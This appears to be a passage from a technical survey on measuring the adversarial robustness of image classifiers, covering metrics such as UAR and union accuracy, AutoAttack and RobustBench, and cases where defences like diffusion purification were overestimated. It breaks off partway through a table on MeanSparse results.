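$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at size εₖ. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy at that size among networks of one fixed design trained against *A*. If there were three sizes instead of six, with model accuracies of 60%, 40% and 20% and ATA values of 80%, 70% and 50%, the sums would be 120 and 200, and the score would be 100 × 120/200 = 60. A score near 100 means that a model not trained against *A* does about as well under that attack as networks that were.

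The division matters because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the six reference accuracies add up to 449.6 for fog and 356.2 for JPEG. A model that averages 50% accuracy under each attack has a sum of 300 for both, so it scores 67 for fog and 84 for JPEG. The JPEG score is higher because the model is closer to the best known defence against that attack.

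Adding the accuracies before dividing also keeps the score stable. At the largest JPEG size the reference accuracy is only 1.1%, so a model with 2.2% would score 200 if that size were scored separately. The extra 1.1 points have little effect on the sum.

### Choosing the sizes

The choice of attack sizes also matters. A network that Kang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist elastic attacks well when the warps were small, but failed at larger ones. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, warned that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse a conclusion.

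Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack in several steps:

1. Find the largest size at which an adversarially trained network still does about as well as an ordinary network on unaltered pictures. On the ImageNet subset, this meant within 3 points of 87%. This is the bottom of the range.
2. Find the smallest size that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. This is the top.
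3. Double the size repeatedly from bottom to top, and work out the reference accuracy at each size.
4. Keep the six sizes whose reference accuracies come closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack.

For Gabor, an attack that overlays a striped noise pattern, candidate sizes ranged from 6.25 to 3,200, and the paper kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. The reference accuracies at these sizes fall from 84.0% to 14.6%, close to the 84.6% and 12.9% for ℓ∞. No such match was possible for fog, whose reference accuracy is still 64.7% at the largest size.

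### What the scores showed

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and averaged their scores over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. The table gives some results for networks trained on other attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
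| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, 16/255 and 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the score on the unforeseen attacks by almost five. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ would see steady improvement. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and gained 0.2 points.

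Some methods that don't use adversarial training raised scores a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. That is less than half the score of the best ℓ2-trained network.

### Union and average accuracy

A model's mean accuracy over several attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them. Tramèr and Boneh therefore defined both average accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies under each attack, and union accuracy, which is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. They considered it more natural for security because an attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image. Average accuracy makes sense if each attack is equally likely and the attacker doesn't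 adapt.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design in six ways and tested them against ℓ∞ changes of 0.03, ℓ2 changes of 0.5 and ℓ1 changes of 12. The averages below are calculated from the separate accuracies for each type of change.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
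| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three attacks | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| All three attacks | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| Combined attack | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |

"Worst of three attacks" and "all three attacks" are training methods that Tramèr and Boneh had proposed. Both run a separate attack in each norm, but the first trains only on the most damaging result and the second trains on all of them. The combined attack is new. At every step, it computes a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Training on it beats training on all three attacks by only 1.3 points on the average but by 6.4 on the union.

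Tramèr and Boneh also compared networks trained on several types of attack with networks trained on only one. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against those changes, and a network trained on ℓ1 changes had 66.2% accuracy against those. A single network that matched both could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, but the best one they trained reached 61.1%.

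Even union accuracy does not cover attacks that combine methods on the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts, and its union accuracy was 65.7%. Splitting the attack budget between a smaller rotation or shift and a smaller ℓ∞ change on the same picture lowered accuracy to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes had a much smaller effect, lowering another network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

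### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a public ranking on CIFAR-10 from nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Their competitiveness ratio also divides by a specialised defence, but separately for each attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Here acc(*h*, *P*) is the accuracy of model *h* under attack *P*, and acc\*(*P*) is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on *P*, averaged over three training runs. One ranking uses the average ratio and the other uses the lowest. In the worked example for UAR, the ratios are 75, 57 and 40, so the average is 57 instead of 60 and the lowest is 40.

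Among 16 published models, the highest average ratio was 67.76 and the highest minimum ratio was 3.30. On at least one attack, a specialist got about 30 times as many pictures right as the model with the 3.30 minimum. That model's accuracy on the attack was at most 3.3%, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The minimum ratio treats each attack separately, so an attacker who could choose among all 180 for each picture would do at least as much damage as any single attack.

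Attacks that move pixels were the hardest for the published models, and no model averaged more than 38.48 against elastic attacks. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one, and Dai and colleagues traced this to the elastic attacks.

Dai and colleagues also found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whereas Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks helped against ℓ∞ attacks. Larger networks may adapt more closely to the attack they train on. These experiments used weaker ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks than the ranking did. One network trained on a million extra generated pictures averaged 69.14, above the top of the ranking, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.

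### ImageNet-UA

In 2023 a larger team, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around a new version of its benchmark, ImageNet-UA. The work also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). ImageNet-UA has 19 attacks, eight of which count towards the score: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, wood (a grain pattern), glitch (shifted colour bands), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and pixel (patchy low resolution). Each attack has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most damage.

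Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the division and defined Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) as the plain mean of a model's accuracies under the eight attacks at one medium size. This removes the need for reference networks, but the score no longer shows how much better a model trained against a given attack would do. They used human accuracy as the reference point instead. Raters chose the correct label for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of unaltered ones, and did worst on the Glitch attack, at 80.2%.

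| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

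Again, ℓ2 training did better than ℓ∞ training on the same network. More surprisingly, large modern networks with no adversarial training did better than both ResNet-50s, and DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, did best. These results depend on searching for damaging settings. With random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%, the reverse of their order under attack.

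DINOv2's lead needs to be tested with stronger attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD hardly changed as the budget grew, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that PGD was failing to find effective perturbations. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran two of the attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three budgets they tried. At 4/255, the same attacks lowered the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight ImageNet-UA attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's score of 27.7% may be far too high.

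Other gains came on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, a network that learned to generate its own training noise for several norms scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training. PixMix blends training images with complex patterns, and adding it to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1%.

### What the denominator depends on

Scores relative to a specialist go out of date when training improves. In the worked example, if better training raised the reference values from 80%, 70% and 50% to 85%, 78% and 62%, the same model's score would fall from 60 to 53. Kang and colleagues recommended keeping the same reference networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, even when testing other designs. This keeps old and new scores comparable, but a high score may then reflect a better network design as much as robustness to new attacks, and a score of 100 no longer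 means that the model is as good as a specialist.

New references can also change a ranking. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another, while model B keeps 40% and 36%. With references of 80% and 40%, A averages 62.5 and B 70. If a better defence against the second attack raises its reference to 80%, A averages 50 and B 47.5.

A poor specialist is a worse reference than an outdated one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Maini, Wong and Kolter, the ℓ1-trained network resisted PGD in that norm reasonably well but kept only 7.9% accuracy once they added gradient-free attacks. With 7.9% as the reference, their ℓ2-trained network would score 590 against ℓ1. Choosing the best of several specialists, as Kang and colleagues did, makes such a weak reference less likely.

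The reference accuracy and the model's accuracy also have to be measured under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the published reference for ℓ∞ at 8/255 is 71.3%, far above the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues measured for their wide network. One reason is that Kang and colleagues required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. A tester who accepts any wrong label but divides by 71.3% will get too low a score.

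Accuracy under attack can only overestimate a model's robustness, but dividing it by a reference model's accuracy can also give a score that is too low. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under attack and its reference keeps 80%, for a score of 75. If a stronger attack lowers them to 50% and 60%, the score rises to 83. Kang and colleagues weren't confident that their elastic attack found the worst warps, so scores against it could be too high or too low.

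The computation required limits how often anyone can update the reference values. Anyone can compute UAR with six tests per attack by using the published values, but a new type of attack requires training a new set of networks. Three training runs for each of MultiRobustBench's 180 attacks would produce 540 networks, and Dai and colleagues covered only CIFAR-10 because the tests alone took so much computation. Defences face a similar limit. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that methods which compute every attack at each training step become very computationally intensive as the list of attacks grows. Less intensive methods pick one attack at a time, either at random or with a preference for those the model resists worst.

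Any list of test attacks is finite, and its attacks are no longer unforeseen once the code is public. Kang and colleagues asked developers not to train on their six test attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues set aside 11 of their 19 attacks for tuning defences, but neither precaution helps with attacks outside the list. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, most research on unforeseen attacks still concentrates on changes people can't see, and researchers understand little about which other attacks a given defence will resist.

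## One fixed attack and a public ranking: AutoAttack and RobustBench, from 2020

An adaptive attack takes time and skill to design, and two testers will rarely design the same one, so their figures are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed attack, AutoAttack, instead. It has no settings to adjust, so anyone can run it on a new defence and get a figure others can reproduce. They meant it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

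### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

PGD needs a step size, and the best choice differs from network to network. Auto-PGD needs only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these is true:

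- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. If 15 of the next 19 raise it, the step size stays at 8/255 until the next checkpoint. The attack explores the allowed set with long steps early on and later refines the best point with shorter ones.

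Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On average, the networks kept 54.0% accuracy under Auto-PGD, only slightly less than the 54.8% they kept under the PGD version that most often did best. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that it sets the step size automatically, which removes the risk of someone choosing a bad one.

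### A loss that rescaling does not affect

Defensive distillation had seemed to work because it inflated the class scores until the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanished. Any network can have this problem, since multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its labels. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that such a change leaves alone, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the raw class scores, and the loss for a picture is

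$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r-t}{s_1-s_3},$$

where *t* is the score of the true class, *r* is the highest score among the other classes, and *s*₁ and *s*₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss is positive only when the model's label is wrong.

If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the true class scores 5, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5.

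The numerator is the score difference that Carlini and Wagner used. It grows with the scores instead of vanishing, so an extreme rescaling could still cause trouble. The denominator uses the third-highest score because with the second-highest the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified picture, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy on clean images and 79.7% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 44.5% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero.

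### Four attacks on each picture

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, for 100 steps.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD with the ratio loss**, which aims at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes separately, with 100 steps for each. On CIFAR-10 this covers every wrong class.
3. **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which Croce and Hein (2019) had introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It is a minimum-norm attack that uses a linear approximation of the boundary between the true class and a target class. It also tries nine targets.
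4. **Square Attack**, which comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture, looks at the new class scores, and keeps the change if it helps the attacker. It uses up to 5,000 such queries and no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

Each attack runs only on pictures that survived the earlier ones, and a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives robust accuracy for seven CIFAR-10 defences under each attack alone and under all four together. The budget is 0.031 for k-winners-take-all and 8/255 for the others.

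| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| PGD adversarial training, 2017 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
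| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these networks. The targeted ratio attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four on any network Croce and Hein tested. The largest gap for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points.

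Square Attack did best on MNIST. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has brightness thresholds that hide gradients. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, while none of the gradient-based attacks reduced it below 90.6%.

### The re-evaluation of earlier defences

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported. The median fall was 3.9 points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. The one exception, which its developers had evaluated using 180 restarts of PGD, scored 0.03 points higher than reported. All nine results for randomised defences also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

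Some of the smaller differences may exist because some developers had tested on only part of the test set, not because of the attack. The sample also leans towards developers who were willing to share their work, since several others did not reply or couldn't provide a network.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, 1.8 points below the original 45.8%. Croce and Hein counted a drop of 3.0 points because they listed the earlier figure as 47.04%. The network still moved up in the comparison. Adversarial interpolation and bilateral training were more than 20 points ahead of it by their developers' figures, but behind it under AutoAttack. The most robust networks in the re-evaluation all used some form of adversarial training.

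### RobustBench's rules

Later that year, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on evaluations sent in by other researchers, and it received too few. RobustBench instead gives every entry the same basic test. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still described it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

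The ranking fixes the datasets, norms and budgets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Changes this small should not alter the true label. Fixing the budgets stops developers from choosing one that makes their own model look better, although a single budget can hide where robustness curves cross.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

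- **Defences with zero gradients**, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient-based attacks can't work on them, and a tester has to build a smooth approximation for each one.
- **Randomised defences.** Their answer to the same picture can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. The randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy and attacks weaker.
- **Defences that run an optimisation at test time**, for instance to clean up a picture before classifying it. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive, and attacks usually need a specially designed loss.

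These rules exclude defences that no fixed attack can test reliably, including some that may work. The second rule excludes randomised smoothing, for example, even though its guarantees don't depend on any attack. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the ranking and promised to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appeared.

To enter the RobustBench ranking, developers must publish a paper and share their trained network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, a sensible precaution after 48 of 49 reported scores had turned out too high. They may remove an entry if its developers never share the network. They can also use the networks to repeat the tests if they adopt a better attack.

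AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Such a result was one of the warning signs on Carlini and colleagues' checklist. The rule came from the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once then cut accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0.16% on this defence with an adaptive attack, so although AutoAttack had revealed a large overestimate, its own figure was still substantially too high.

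Anyone may submit an adaptive evaluation, and the ranking shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its lowest accuracy under any attack. RobustBench's website calls adaptive and standardised tests complementary, because adaptive attacks are slow and can't be standardised. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the extra evaluations only added another targeted gradient attack to AutoAttack.

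Even with the attack fixed, two entries may differ in more than their training method. Croce and colleagues therefore record each network's architecture and whether it used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage. The number of test images also matters. A tutorial reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page runs two of the four attacks on 50 images and gets 52% robust accuracy for the network trained with extra unlabelled images. The full AutoAttack gives 59.5% for the same network on all 10,000 test images.

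### Dummy classes

A defence can follow all of RobustBench's rules and still get a robustness score that is far too high. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed this for defences that add dummy classes. On CIFAR-10, such a network has 20 outputs, one for each real class and one for each class's dummy partner. Training teaches it to label ordinary cats "cat" and attacked cats "dummy cat". At test time, both answers count as "cat".

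Suppose a picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat", 1 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". An ordinary attack treats any other score rising above "cat" as a success, and training has made "dummy cat" the easiest score to raise. The attack may end with scores of 2, 5 and 3, in the same order. The highest score is then "dummy cat", which counts as "cat", so the final answer is still correct. To cause a real error, the attacker has to raise "dog" above both of the other scores.

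Yu and colleagues changed the attack's loss so that it lowers the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat" together, with more weight on whichever is higher. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for three versions of adversarial training with dummy classes.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Dummy-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.8% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
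| MART | 80.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Consistency training | 89.5% | 57.2% | 31.3% |

The 29.5% is well below the 44.0% of the 2017 network, so a defence that seemed to improve on PGD adversarial training by more than 14 points may have reduced robustness. All four attacks in AutoAttack have the same unsuitable goal. The warning flag compares Square Attack with the other three, so it may miss a fault that all four share.

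### Masked gradients in TRADES

TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, scaled by a weight β, to the ordinary loss when the model predicts different probabilities for a picture and an attacked copy of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100 ten times with β = 3, changing only the random seed. Seven of the ten runs showed gradient masking, which they defined as accuracy at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

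| Training run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the one that is about half as robust. AutoAttack exposed this failure of PGD, but AutoAttack relied heavily on Square Attack, as each of its three gradient-based attacks left about 19% accuracy. The true robust accuracy may be lower still, because repeated runs of Square Attack reduced accuracy much further on the k-winners-take-all network.

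The masking depends on the training settings. It appeared in all ten runs with β = 1 and in none with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found it in one of 18 runs. A robustness figure for a training method can therefore depend on which run the developers tested.

### Diffusion-based purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it before an ordinary network classifies the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, so that the diffusion model removes both. They reported up to 5.44 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training had achieved. RobustBench's rules exclude DiffPure because it is randomised, but its developers still used AutoAttack for the comparison.

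An attacker needs a gradient that passes back through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the denoising with fewer steps, which let them compute a gradient directly. They then ran PGD with gradients averaged over random draws. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with the directly computed gradients.

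They also compared this attack with AutoAttack and with the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on defences without usable gradients. They tested two other methods that purify images with generative models, ADP and GDMP. The figures are for 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Defence | Backward-pass approximation | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
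|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | not given | 24.1% |

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the choice of attack mattered much less, with DiffPure at 81.7% under AutoAttack and 79.5% under PGD.

AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identified a flaw in it. The program accepts an altered picture as soon as the model gets it wrong once. If the model misclassifies a barely altered picture one time in ten, the program may keep that picture after one chance error, and the model will probably get it right in the final test. Checking each candidate 20 times and keeping the one that fooled the model most often lowered measured accuracy by up to 10 points, bringing it close to the accuracy measured with PGD using averaged gradients.

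Part of the apparent robustness may arise because gradients are hard to compute. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purification was vulnerable when it added only a little noise, and attributed this partly to the shorter process being easier to differentiate.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that a single test can also understate the danger, because a real attacker may be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. If a randomised defence gets an attacked picture right 90% of the time, it gets it right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attributed purification's high scores to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each picture only once. The number of attempts allowed is part of the threat model, but AutoAttack has no setting for it.

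*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure under an attack from DiffBreak that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. That attack doesn't keep to a norm budget, so the 0.0% can't be compared directly with the 46.8% at 8/255.

### Comparable scores and defences that fit the test

The strongest argument for a fixed attack is the inconsistent testing it replaced. Before AutoAttack, each developer used a different test, so a reader would have ranked two defences above PGD adversarial training when they belonged well below it. A shared test corrected that ranking and required no more computation than most research groups had available. Adaptive attacks alone could not have done this for more than 50 networks.

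The weakness comes from the same openness, because developers can run AutoAttack as often as they like and publish the version of a defence that scores best. This favours robust models. Even if developers don't intend it, it also favours models whose failures AutoAttack happens to miss, a property Uesato and colleagues called obscurity. Croce and colleagues foresaw the problem, so they invited adaptive evaluations from the start.

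The reliability of an AutoAttack score therefore depends on the defence. For ordinary adversarial training, several years of further attacks have changed the scores very little. On RobustBench, the best and second-best attacks on the 2017 CIFAR-10 network differed by 0.03 points. For defences that work in a new way, AutoAttack has overstated robust accuracy by at least 16 points on DiffPure and 29 on one network with dummy classes. A new kind of defence needs testing with an adaptive attack before its score can support a claim of progress.

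Researchers sometimes keep the standard test even when they know it is too weak. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes another purification method, cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences and that PGD with averaged gradients works better. But it still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. Using the same attack doesn't make the comparison fair if the attack misses far more failures in one kind of defence than in the other. DiffPure scores 63.6% under AutoAttack, almost 20 points ahead of the 2017 network, but 46.8% under the stronger attack, less than three points ahead.

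## How far robust accuracy has risen, where it may stop, and what it costs

Researchers have tracked progress mainly by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. RobustBench lists this score for 98 robust networks and, for comparison, for an ordinary network trained without any attempt to make it robust, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0.0% under attack. A program that always answered "cat" would score 10%, because the ten classes are equally common and no change to an image would affect its answer.

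A model would score 100% if it correctly labeled all 10,000 test pictures and every permitted alteration of each. Each percentage point represents 100 pictures.

### From 44% to 74%

These entries from the ranking show the main steps. The robust figure is the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced the model. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times as wide they are as in a basic network.

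| Year | Training | Network | Added pictures | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | With unlabelled pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion models | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
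| 2024 | Scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Much of the rise came from training on more data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the source of the 2020 entry, also trained a WideResNet-70-16 on the CIFAR-10 images alone. That network reached 57.1%, almost nine points less than the 2020 entry. A year later, a much smaller network trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.5%. Larger networks also helped, since with the same 100 million images a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.4% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.1%.

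*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied only the training data for a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training pictures came from a diffusion model, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%.

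Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit of synthetic images to less overfitting, since a network that rarely trains on the same image twice has less chance to memorise it. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes two other remedies for robust overfitting. One is to stop training early, and the other is to look for parameters where small shifts hardly change the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation does the latter by attacking the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

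On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with weight perturbation and no extra images reaches 56.2% robust accuracy, three points more than the TRADES network with the same architecture. When real images are added to the training data, weight perturbation improves a WideResNet-28-10 by half a point. A smaller gain would be expected if the extra images had already removed most of the overfitting, although the networks may differ in other ways.

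Low-compute training has also improved. Fast adversarial training uses a single attack step, and the model can suddenly lose all robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small ResNet-18 trained this way, six points more than the wide network of 2017. The basic method failed in about half its runs, while none of the four runs with a safeguard failed. Four runs would all survive by luck about one time in 16, so the evidence for the safeguard is weaker than the evidence for the score.

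### Scores above 74%

*VanillaBench* lists a different network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. It is the 2024 network that scored 73.71%, with an addition called MeanSparse, which removes small variations of the network's internal values around their averages. The idea is that attacks rely on these variations more than ordinary recognition does.

Removing them also flattens the network's response and can hide gradients. The 75.28% is the score under AutoAttack alone, and accuracy fell to 73.10% when testers ran Auto-PGD with the backward-pass approximation. RobustBench therefore ranks the network second, behind the one it was built from. The same happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with one on RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

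| Dataset and original network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
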